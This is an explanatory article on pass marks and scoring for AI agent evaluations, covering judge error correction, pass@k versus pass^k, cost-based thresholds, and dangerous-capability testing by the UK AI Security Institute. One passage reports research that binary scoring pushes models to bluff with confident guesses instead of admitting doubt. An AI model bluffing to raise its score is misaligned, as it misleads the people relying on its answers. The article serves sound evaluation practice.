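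The choice of format can also affect which judge an evaluator trusts. People and models may resolve the same unclear case differently when they have to pick one answer, so a judge that matches people's forced choices isn't always the one that best matches their actual views. In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the paper's new method.

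The company can test its own criteria this way before relying on a model judge. Two accountants could review the same 50 workbooks and record which verdicts they consider reasonable for each check. If they often consider both pass and fail reasonable on the check for outside evidence, neither a longer scale nor a better model will resolve the ambiguity. The company would have to decide whether its own list of receipts is enough. It could then rewrite the check as "A bank statement supports each payment", which should be easy to answer yes or no.

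## How often is a verdict near the pass mark wrong?

Even if every check has a clear answer, the company can reach the wrong verdict about the agent. Suppose it will adopt the agent only if at least 70% of the agent's workbooks are good enough to file. It gives the agent 81 sets of old accounts, and accountants approve 58 of the workbooks, or 72%. The agent passes, but it could easily have scored 68% on 81 other sets of accounts.

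Educational testers describe this risk with two figures. Classification accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Classification consistency is the share that would stay the same if everyone took a second, equivalent test. In *Practical Issues in Estimating Classification Accuracy and Consistency with R Package cacIRT*, Lathrop (2015) relates accuracy to the validity of the verdicts and consistency to their reliability. A judge that passes every workbook is perfectly consistent, but its accuracy equals the share of workbooks that deserve to pass.

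### The agent that scored 72%

Rudner's 2005 method estimates both figures for a single test-taker. It assumes the true score follows a bell curve centred on the observed score, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. Rudner designed it for ability estimates from item response theory, but the same arithmetic works for a pass rate.

The agent's observed pass rate of 0.72 has a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 81), or 0.05, so it is (0.72 − 0.70) / 0.05 = 0.4 standard errors above the pass mark of 0.70. About 66% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.4 standard errors below its centre, so the agent's true rate has a 66% chance of being above the mark, and the verdict has a 34% chance of being a false pass.

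Two further tests agree if the agent passes both or fails both. If it has a 66% chance of passing each, they agree 0.66² + 0.34² = 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Verdicts quickly become more dependable as the score moves away from the mark:

| Observed pass rate | Standard errors above the mark | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.72 | 0.4 | 66% | 55% |
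| 0.75 | 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Lee (2005), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy Under the Compound Multinomial Model*, explains why accuracy is usually higher than consistency. If *p* is the chance of a correct verdict, accuracy exceeds consistency by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is between one half and 1.

The 55% chance that the two further tests agree is probably too low, because it assumes the agent's true rate is exactly 0.72. If the true rate can vary along the bell curve, the chance rises to about 68%, because the agent may be well above or well below the mark, and both tests will then tend to give the same verdict. The 66% for accuracy doesn't change.

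To be 95% sure that an agent scoring 72% is above a pass mark of 70%, the company would need a standard error of about 0.012, which takes roughly 1,360 sets of accounts. If the agent had scored 85%, 81 sets would have been more than enough.

### How accurate is a whole test?

For a group of test-takers, accuracy and consistency are averages, so they depend on how many people score near the pass mark. Lathrop applied Rudner's approach to a 46-question test, with a pass mark of 27, that over 2,800 students took in an online university course. The verdicts were 87.9% accurate and 83.3% consistent. Those averages combine students near 27, who have close to an even chance of passing, with students at 40, who are practically certain to pass.

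The way testers calculate the score can also change the verdict. Lathrop compared verdicts based on the number of correct answers with verdicts based on an ability estimate, which takes account of which questions the student got right. The two agreed for 93.3% of the students, but 192 passed under one method and failed under the other.

Rudner's approach requires a statistical model of every question. Livingston and Lewis's 1995 method needs only the distribution of scores, their reliability, the lowest and highest possible scores, and the pass mark. It also works with partial credit, so it suits rubric scores. The method has four main steps.

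1. Find the "effective test length", the number of equally difficult pass-fail questions that would give scores of the same precision. With average score μ, standard deviation σ and reliability *r*, it is [(μ − min)(max − μ) − *r*σ²] / [σ²(1 − *r*)].
2. Estimate how the true scores are distributed, usually by assuming that they follow a flexible family of curves called the four-parameter beta distribution.
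3. For each true score, calculate the chance of every possible result on a test of that length. A student with a true score of 60% gets each question right with probability 0.6.
4. Count how often the result falls on the same side of the mark as the true score, which gives accuracy, and how often two results fall on the same side, which gives consistency.

Lee's example is a state science test with 40 one-point questions and seven worth up to three points each. The average score was 35.7 out of 61, with a standard deviation of 9.57, and the test's reliability was 0.848. The formula gives an effective length of about 59 questions.

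Wolkowitz and Smith point out that real questions vary in difficulty, although the method seems to tolerate this. The method is also more biased on tests with few questions, which is a problem for a rubric with ten checks. Wolkowitz and Smith also apply a simpler method to a ten-question test with a reliability of 0.60. A test-taker has a 68.1% chance of failing one test and a 55.0% chance of failing both of two tests. So 2 × (0.681 − 0.550), or 26%, of test-takers would get different verdicts on the two tests, which makes the test about 74% consistent.

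The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations, call for testers to report this kind of figure. For tests used to classify people, Standard 2.16 calls only for an estimate of consistency, meaning the percentage of people who would get the same classification twice.

Educational testers need models to estimate how often a verdict would change on a retest, because people remember a test they have already taken. AI evaluators can rerun the agent with no memory of its first attempt and count how often the verdict changes. But repeating the same tasks doesn't show what would happen on different ones.

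Once the company has chosen a pass mark of 70%, the agent's true rate is either above it or below it, and a test on 81 workbooks may put it on the wrong side. Some testers still object to calling any verdict false. In *Standard Setting, Cut-Scores, and Incorrect Decisions*, a discussion between James and Stone, Stone argues that a properly set standard is a defined body of content, and that disagreeing with the standard doesn't show that a result is false. Stone is right that statistics can't settle whether 70% is the right mark. Stone also accepts that models should account for error, and objects more strongly to deciding someone's future on a single score.

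### Which errors do more attempts remove?

An AI system's pass rate can be wrong because of which tasks happened to be in the suite, because the system's results vary between attempts, or because the judge makes mistakes. Running every task several times mainly reduces the error from variation between attempts.

Suppose the suite has *n* tasks, the agent attempts each one *k* times, and *pᵢ* is its chance of completing task *i*. If the tasks are a random sample of the work the company cares about, then:

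variance of the pass rate = (variance of *pᵢ*) / *n* + (average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *nk*

Increasing *k* shrinks only the second term. For example, an agent might always complete 56% of the tasks, never complete 12%, and complete the other 32% half the time. Its average pass rate is 72%, and the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5.0 points |
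| 81 | 8 | 4.0 points |
| 81 | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 648 | 1 | 1.8 points |

Running 81 tasks eight times each costs about as much as running 648 tasks once each, but reduces the error far less. However, writing the 567 extra tasks may be much more expensive. The first term also doesn't matter if the company only wants to know how well the agent does on these 81 tasks.

Running more attempts or adding more tasks won't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. If a model judge always accepts the company's own receipts as outside evidence, running it ten times on each workbook won't help. Even random mistakes will distort a pass rate, because false passes and false fails usually don't cancel out.

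### How a judge's mistakes distort a pass rate

Suppose 10% of 1,000 workbooks are acceptable. A model judge passes 90% of the acceptable workbooks (its sensitivity) and fails 90% of the unacceptable ones (its specificity). It therefore passes 90 of the 100 acceptable workbooks and 90 of the 900 unacceptable ones. The measured pass rate is 18%, though the true rate is 10%, and half of the passes are false.

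With θ as the true pass rate, *q*₁ as sensitivity and *q*₀ as specificity, the judge's expected pass rate is:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

The same judge distorts other true rates differently:

| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% | 50% |

This judge makes weak agents look better and strong agents look worse. It also shrinks every difference between agents by a fifth, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as eight. If a judge wrongly passes bad answers more often than it wrongly fails good ones, the bias changes direction at a higher true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good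 ones. That judge overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above.

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For the 18% pass rate, this is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for model judges. The formula corrects the rate but doesn't identify which 90 of the 180 passing workbooks are unacceptable.

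### What the correction costs

Someone has to find out the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample of work, called the calibration set. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, where *n* is the number of workbooks that only the judge has marked, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable workbooks in the calibration set:

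variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

A larger test set shrinks only the first of the three terms in the brackets. Suppose accountants check 200 random workbooks and find 20 acceptable, and the judge alone marks another 1,000. The standard error of the corrected rate is about 3.1 points, and it would still be 2.7 points if the judge marked a million more workbooks.

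Lee and colleagues also show how to choose the calibration set. When few workbooks are acceptable, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often the judge passes bad ones, so the accountants should spend most of their time checking bad workbooks. Checking 100 of each kind instead would raise the standard error from 3.1 to 3.7 points.

The accountants could also ignore the judge and use the pass rate in their own sample of 200. At a true rate of 10%, that estimate has a standard error of only 2.1 points, which makes it more precise than the corrected judge's estimate. At a true rate of 50%, using the judge helps slightly, reducing the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.3. Lee and colleagues also find that whether a corrected judge beats human review alone depends on the true rate and the quality of the judge.

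A newer method, PPI++, combines the two sources of information:

estimate = (humans' pass rate on the sample) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The analyst sets λ close to 0 if the judge's verdicts say little about the humans' verdicts, and higher if they say more. These are the results for the workbooks when the true rate is 10%:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
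|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 18% | 1.2 points |
| Judge's pass rate, corrected | 10% | 3.1 points |
| Accountants' sample alone | 10% | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 10% | 1.7 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest standard error, so an evaluator who reported it with the usual margin of error would be confident in a wrong figure.

### When the correction makes things worse

To save labour, an evaluator might calibrate the judge on one agent's work and apply the same correction to another's. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of good and bad work changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether the work is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when that condition fails.

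For example, a new version of the reconciliation agent might write more persuasive explanations, so that the judge catches only 80% of its bad workbooks instead of 90%. Suppose the judge passes 90% of acceptable workbooks from either agent, and 50% of the old agent's workbooks are acceptable but only 45% of the new one's. The judge then passes 50% of the old agent's workbooks and 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 51.5% of the new one's. Correcting both rates with the old agent's calibration gives 50% and about 52%, so the worse agent appears better.

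The correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. A weak judge has a small *J*, so any mismatch in the calibration has a larger effect. In Fiedler's simulations, one model was truly five points better than the other. When *J* was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, applying the same correction to both gave a result further from the truth than applying none.

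Fiedler found the same problem with real answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a multiple-choice benchmark. On mathematics questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology questions, its *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. In biology, a comparison that used the same calibration for both models ranked the wrong model higher, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

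Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each model, with a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference between the two *J*s excludes zero, sharing the calibration is hard to defend. If it includes zero, the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. PPI++ avoids this problem because it uses human verdicts on each model's own work, but sharing the calibration was meant to avoid the expense of collecting those verdicts.

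### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's results on repeated attempts at a task can also have a pass mark. Evaluators use two extreme ones. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.8% and a pass^4 of 0.8⁴ = 41%. Marks in between are possible too:

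| Successes required in four attempts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.8% |
| At least 2 | 97% |
| At least 3 | 82% |
| All 4 | 41% |

Pass@k is useful if someone can recognize the good attempt and discard the others, as when a program can check a mathematical proof. The company wants a good workbook every month, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. The names are easy to confuse. Khanal and colleagues cite a 25% result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, as "pass@8", although it is the share of tasks on which all eight attempts succeeded.

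That result also shows why the simple formula fails for a whole suite. The agent, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on 61% of single attempts. If every task had a 61% chance of success, it would have completed only 0.61⁸, or 2%, of the tasks eight times in a row. But tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always completes a quarter of the tasks and succeeds 48% of the time on the rest would also average 61% on single attempts, and it would complete 25% of the tasks on all eight attempts. Many other mixtures would also fit.

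Averaging *pᵢ*^*k* over tasks gives a higher result than raising the average *pᵢ* to the power *k*, unless every task is equally difficult. In the most extreme case, an agent always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the others, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 80% for every *k*. Results on the audit workpapers from *FinancialAuditBench* are closer to this case than to the case of equal difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts. If the workpapers had been equally difficult, it would have passed all eight attempts on 5% of them, but it did so on 44%.

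A similar problem affects estimates for a single task. If an agent succeeds on five of six attempts, (5/6)⁴ gives a pass^4 estimate of 48%. This method overestimates pass^4 on average, because overestimating the success rate raises its fourth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. An evaluator can instead calculate the share of all possible groups of four attempts that contain only successes. Five of the 15 possible groups exclude the failed attempt, so the estimate is 33%.

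### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. Its 544 questions cover skills such as counting objects in a picture and following formatting instructions. They come in families of four, each built from one original question. Each original had to be easy for people, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

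Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all of them correctly on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but earned credit for an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families. For each of the 18 models, the share of families it solved at least once was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time.

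If Astra's mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have completed only 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It actually completed 92.4%, so its mistakes were concentrated in roughly ten of the 136 families. This helps users who can identify those families. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text.

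Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some model had already got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Perfect consistency is also hard for people. According to Faisal, the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. A person who had that chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would answer a whole family of questions correctly only about 21% of the time.

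Grading mistakes also add up over 16 answers, as they do over the ten checks on a workbook. If the grader randomly rejected one correct answer in 200, a perfect model would score about 92%.

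## Which decisions call for pass-fail and which for a scale?

A verdict near the pass mark may be little better than chance, but how much that matters depends on how the verdict will be used. Statisticians represent a use with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible mistake. In *Reliability of test scores and decisions*, Traub and Rowley (1980) sort the research on pass-fail decisions by loss function and note that the choice of function is sometimes implicit.

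### Threshold loss and squared-error loss

In mastery testing, pupils move on to the next unit if they have learned the current one and get more help if they haven't. Hambleton and Novick, in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, argued in 1972 that the teacher only needs to know which of these to do. They therefore used threshold loss, which assigns a fixed penalty to a false pass, a possibly different fixed penalty to a false fail, and none to a correct verdict. Under squared-error loss, the penalty is instead the square of the distance between the estimate and the truth, so it is four times as large for an error of ten points as for an error of five.

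Suppose the reconciliation agent's true pass rate is 71% and the company requires 70%. One test estimates the rate at 69% and another at 95%. Squared-error loss is 144 times as large for the 95% estimate, because it is off by 24 points instead of two. Threshold loss is zero for the 95% estimate, because it leads to the right verdict, while the 69% estimate incurs the full loss for a false fail.

A graded judgment suits squared-error loss, while a pass-fail verdict is enough under threshold loss. If an evaluator's beliefs about the true rate have mean *m* and variance *v*, the expected squared error of reporting a number *r* is *v* + (*r* − *m*)². This is smallest when *r* = *m*, so the best report is a point on the scale. A verdict is a poor substitute because it leaves too much uncertainty about the rate. If agents' true rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best guess based only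 on a correct "pass" or "fail" at 70% would typically be off by about 18 points. Under threshold loss, a correct verdict already brings the loss to zero, so the person acting on it doesn't need the exact rate, though the evaluator still needs a score to reach the verdict.

Hambleton and Novick thought squared-error loss was wrong for mastery decisions, and criticized Livingston for basing a reliability measure on squared distances from the cut score. They also conceded that sorting pupils into masters and non-masters might not count as "measurement".

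Many real losses fall between the two. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* describes how to choose a cut score with a linear loss, which grows in proportion to the distance from the standard. Van der Linden's *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests* also covers an S-shaped loss. The loss from adopting an agent is probably closest to linear. An agent with a true rate of 69% produces one more bad workbook per hundred than the company's 70% requirement allows, and an agent with a rate of 40% produces thirty more.

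### How sure does the company have to be?

Under threshold loss, the costs determine how sure the company must be before it accepts the agent. Let *C* be the cost of a false pass, *D* the cost of a false fail, and *p* the probability that the agent is adequate. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pD*. Accepting is at least as good when (1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *pD*, which rearranges to:

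*p* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The decision depends only on how much worse one mistake is than the other, so nobody has to measure how bad each one is on its own. In Hambleton and Novick's example, a false pass is eight times as bad as a false fail, and a pupil has an 85% chance of having mastered the unit. If a false fail counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 for passing the pupil and 0.85 for failing the pupil. The pupil should fail, despite probably knowing the material, because a pass would require a probability of at least 8/9, or about 89%.

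If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, the company should pass the agent only when the probability that it meets the requirement is at least 90%. Suppose the requirement is a true pass rate of at least 0.70, the test has a standard error of 0.05, and the company considered every rate equally likely before the test. Ninety percent of a bell curve lies above a point 1.28 standard errors below its centre, so the agent has to score at least 0.70 + 1.28 × 0.05, or about 0.76.

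| How many times as bad a false pass is | Required probability | Working pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.73 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.76 |
| 19 | 95% | 0.78 |
| 99 | 99% | 0.82 |

The agent that scored 72% had a 66% chance of meeting the standard, so the company should accept it only if a false pass is less than about twice as bad as a false fail.

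Shepard doubts that officials can state such ratios precisely. They may know that a false pass is worse without knowing whether it is one and a half times or three times as bad, so she advises them to try several plausible ratios and see how the results change. In this example, raising the ratio from two to three raises the requirement by one workbook out of 81. Zieky and Perie add that the ratio is sometimes obvious, as when an unfit pilot might get a licence, but in most schools it depends on people's values and no data can settle it.

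The formula also explains their point that a test needs no pass mark if one of the errors is harmless. If *C* is zero, the required probability is zero, so the company should accept everything.

Two of the assumptions matter a good deal, the form of the loss and, even more, the flat prior. With a linear loss, where each point below the standard counts nine times as much as each point above it, the working mark is about 0.74 instead of 0.76, because the agents most likely to pass wrongly are only just below the standard. Instead of a flat prior, Hambleton and Novick recommend using the results of the rest of a pupil's group, since a high score from a weak group is more likely to be luck. Suppose the company has tried many similar agents, and their true rates averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.764 then has only a 68% chance of meeting the standard, and it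 would have to score about 0.81 to reach 90%.

### Guard bands in engineering

Engineers face the same problem when they test whether a part meets its specification. They call the margin between the required value and the working pass mark a guard band. The guide *Evaluation of measurement data* from JCGM (2012), a joint committee of measurement organizations, gives the example of a metal container that must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals. A destructive test measured its bursting strength as 509.7 kilopascals, with a standard uncertainty of 8.6. The estimate is 2.3 standard uncertainties above the limit, so there is a 99% chance that the container met the specification.

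Engineers call a rule without a guard band "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". A guard band reduces false passes but increases false fails. An agent whose true rate is 0.75 meets the company's standard, but with a mark of 0.764 it would fail the test about 60% of the time. More testing is the only way to reduce both errors. With 648 sets of accounts instead of 81, the working mark would fall to about 0.72.

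Engineers usually choose the acceptable risk directly instead of deriving it from how bad each kind of error is. ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists several standard rules in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). One international standard for measuring manufactured parts limits the risk of a false pass to 5%, which would put the agent's mark at 0.78. ILAC's own 2009 rule limits it to 2.5%, which would put the mark at 0.80. Each limit implies how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. A 5% limit makes sense if a false pass is 19 times as bad. For speeding tickets, ILAC cites a rule that requires 99.9% certainty that the driver exceeded the speed limit, which makes sense if a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as a missed offence.

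ILAC leaves the choice of rule to the laboratory's customer, who bears the risk of a wrong verdict. Like the laboratory, a benchmark's publisher doesn't know how much a mistake would harm each reader. It can publish scores with standard errors and let readers set their own pass marks. But a guard band based on the standard error doesn't protect against a judge that consistently passes bad work.

### Five uses of a result

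The costs of a mistake differ between uses, and so does the best report:

| Use | What makes a mistake costly | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Choosing a much worse model | Graded score |
| Tracking progress | Misjudging the size of a change | Graded scores, including the weakest work |
| Diagnosing failures | Fixing the wrong fault | A separate verdict on each check |
| Accepting work without review | Letting bad work through | Pass-fail, with a mark based on costs |
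| Accepting work that a person will finish | Time spent on repairs | Estimated repair time |

To rank models, evaluators should normally use a scale. Someone who picks the slightly worse of two similar models loses little, so the size of the gap between models matters, and comparing pass rates also takes more tasks. A scale helps most when nearly every attempt fails. On the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent at launch completed only about six projects, so one chance success could change the ranking. The benchmark therefore also reports an Elo score, a rating based on comparisons between agents' work. If two agents both complete a project, raters compare the quality of the results, which the pass rate ignores. A buyer who can only use finished work should still rank agents by pass rate, even though this requires a larger test.

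Tracking progress also calls for a scale. Shepard argues against using pass rates to judge school programs, because they reflect gains only near the cutoff. If an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the pass mark is 85, raising its average from 40 to 60 leaves the pass rate below 1%, while raising the average from 75 to 85 increases the pass rate from 16% to 50%. But an average can rise when only the best work has improved. Shepard suggests tracking the quartiles too. For the company, the lowest quarter of workbooks would show whether the worst ones are getting better.

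She also warns against comparing pass rates across subjects. If 10% of pupils fail reading and 35% fail mathematics, the mathematics teaching may be worse or the mathematics standard may be stricter. Similarly, if an agent passes 90% of reconciliations and 65% of tax returns, it may be worse at tax returns or the standard for them may be stricter. METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem because it uses human performance as a common standard and varies the length of the task.

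A developer who wants to diagnose failures needs the separate verdicts, because a total doesn't show what went wrong. Pass-fail works well for a narrow check, such as whether each payment is in the right month. Inferring which skill is missing is harder. Besides the model in which a question requires every skill on a list, Jo and Wilson describe one in which any of the skills is enough, because there are several ways to reach the answer, and one in which the skills form a network, with some depending on others. If an agent puts payments in the wrong month, it may be misreading dates or matching the wrong entries. If it gets dates right in other tasks, the developer should check the matching first. A wrong diagnosis usually wastes some effort before the developer discovers it. Shepard makes a similar point about classrooms, where teachers can tolerate more errors in their judgments because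 a pupil who moves on too soon will visibly struggle.

### Filing the workbook without reading it

When nobody will read the workbook, the company needs a pass-fail judgment, because it must either file the whole workbook or not file it. Snapinn and Jiang generally object to cutoffs in drug trials, but they make an exception for cutoffs that trigger a real decision, such as surgery or admission to hospital.

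The cost-ratio rule applies to a single workbook just as it does to the whole agent. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false fail, a workbook should pass only if it has at least a 90% chance of being acceptable. In the earlier example with 200 workbooks, only those with full marks meet that threshold, since 94% of them were acceptable.

Even a workbook with full marks may need an accountant to read it before it is filed. Of the 48 workbooks with full marks, the accountants would have filed 45 and held back three. If a false pass is more than 45/3, or 15, times as bad as a false fail, an accountant should read every workbook. At this company, a needless check takes half an hour and tracing an error takes a day, a ratio of about 16. Whether to file any workbook unread is therefore a close call, and three bad workbooks are too few to settle it. The pass mark is already at its maximum,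 so the company would have to add better checks to make unread filing safer.

The agent could also help by admitting doubt. If it delivers a workbook with a note that it couldn't verify one payment, an accountant can check that payment. Under strict pass-fail scoring, this workbook does no better than one with a confident mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such scoring encourages models to bluff. It examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

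The paper proposes stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. The agent is then applying the cost-ratio rule to its own work. This scoring would help the company only if the agent can judge its own reliability reasonably well.

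### Giving the workbook to an accountant to finish

If an accountant will read and correct every workbook, the useful question is how long the corrections will take. Pass-fail results don't answer it, and the share of checks passed can be misleading too, as three invented workbooks show:

| Fault | Checks passed | Strict verdict | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing bank statement | 9 | Fail | 5 minutes |
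| Four layout faults | 6 | Fail | 20 minutes |
| Wrong closing balance | 9 | Fail | 3 hours |

The best scale here is minutes of repair, which METR also estimated for its coding agent's patches. The company can add up the minutes to plan its staffing, but it can't calculate repair time from a pass rate. If repairs average 24 minutes, a hundred workbooks need 40 hours of an accountant's time, plus the time to read them.

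The accountant should still discard a draft that needs too much repair. If a reconciliation takes four hours from scratch and reading the draft takes half an hour, using the draft saves time only if repairs take less than three and a half hours. But a mistake near this cutoff wastes little time. Someone who keeps a draft that needs three hours and 40 minutes of repairs loses ten minutes. The loss grows with distance from the cutoff, so a rough estimate is good enough for most workbooks.

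If the accountant catches every fault, a false pass does no harm and the company needs no pass mark for quality. That would change if accountants began to skim workbooks that the automated checks had passed. The company could check whether they were doing this by occasionally putting a known error into a workbook with full marks.

### Reporting a score and a verdict together

An evaluator who doesn't know how readers will use a result can report more than one number. One way is to show the pass mark on the scale. *Remote Labor Index* does this by fixing the human freelancers' Elo score at 1,000, so an agent's rating shows how it compares with other agents and how far it is from the human standard. The agent's automation rate is the probability that its work ties with or beats the human's.

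ILAC describes a four-value verdict that shows how close a result is to the limit. With a guard band of 0.10 on each side of 0.70, an agent that scores above 0.80 passes and one that scores below 0.60 fails. Between them, a score above 0.70 is a "conditional pass" and a score below it is a "conditional fail". The agent that scored 0.72 gets a conditional pass, so the company knows that more testing could reverse the verdict.

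Snapinn and Jiang recommend showing results at several cutoffs and plotting the whole distribution. For a reconciliation with ten checks, this takes only a few table rows. The table compares the agent from the 200-workbook example with a second, invented agent.

| Checks passed | Current agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 24% | 35% |
| At least 9 | 45% | 42% |
| At least 8 | 62.5% | 50% |
| At least 7 | 80% | 60% |

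The rival produces more workbooks with full marks, so it suits a company that wants to file them unread. The current agent produces fewer very bad workbooks, so it probably suits a company whose accountants finish the work. No single pass mark would show both facts. Zieky and Perie give a similar reason for setting a different cut score for each purpose of a test. A university may require better English from students of English than from students of mathematics, and a compromise score might suit neither department.

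### Won't people just quote the number they like?

One objection to reporting several numbers is that everyone will quote the most convenient one. The rival's maker would accurately advertise 35% against 24%, and the current agent's maker would just as accurately advertise 80% against 60%. On the audit workpapers, a seller could say that Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the checks, and a critic could say that it failed 31% of the time.

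Publishing only one number wouldn't remove the problem, because the choice of number would still determine which system wins, and readers couldn't see that another pass mark reverses the order. But the objection is a good reason to choose the main number before seeing the results. ILAC expects laboratories and customers to agree on the decision rule before measuring, since the same item can pass with one guard band and fail with a wider one, and it requires laboratories to state the rule in their reports. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify their assumptions. Snapinn and Jiang would normally test whether a difference is real on the original scale, and use the cutoffs only to judge whether it is large enough to matter. Testing on the original scale prevents an evaluator from trying ten pass marks and reporting only the one that shows a difference.

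These rules bind only evaluators, so advertisers and journalists will continue to quote results selectively. A buyer can do more to limit this by choosing its measure before asking for bids. The company could tell both makers that it will compare the share of workbooks with full marks if it plans to file them unread, or the average repair time if its accountants will finish them.

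## How are pass marks used to judge whether a model is dangerous?

Unlike the company with the reconciliation agent, a developer testing whether its model could break into a power company's network hopes the model will fail, because a pass suggests that the model is dangerous. The more serious error in such a test is usually a false fail, where the model has the dangerous ability but the test doesn't show it.

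*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies as levels of ability that would pose severe risks if left unaddressed. As tests show a model approaching a threshold, the developer must protect the model more strictly and may have to keep it from the public.

Evaluators combine verdicts on single tasks into a score for the whole suite, which then informs a decision under the policy. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a set of hacking puzzles in which the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles. Someone then has to decide whether 73% means that the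 model has reached a threshold in a policy. This decision is the hardest step, because the policy describes what an attacker could do in the real world, while the score is based on puzzles solved in a laboratory.

### Which way the margin moves

Under the cost-ratio rule, the company that considered a false pass nine times as bad as a false fail had to raise its working mark from 70% to 76%. If a developer considers a missed danger nine times as bad as needless safeguards, it should add the safeguards once the danger is 10% likely, so the same calculation lowers the mark to 64%.

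Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict evaluation needlessly restricts useful models, and that people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears.

Such a margin doesn't help with false fails that have a systematic cause. In one of its hacking suites, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security firm Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

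### Ruling a capability in or out

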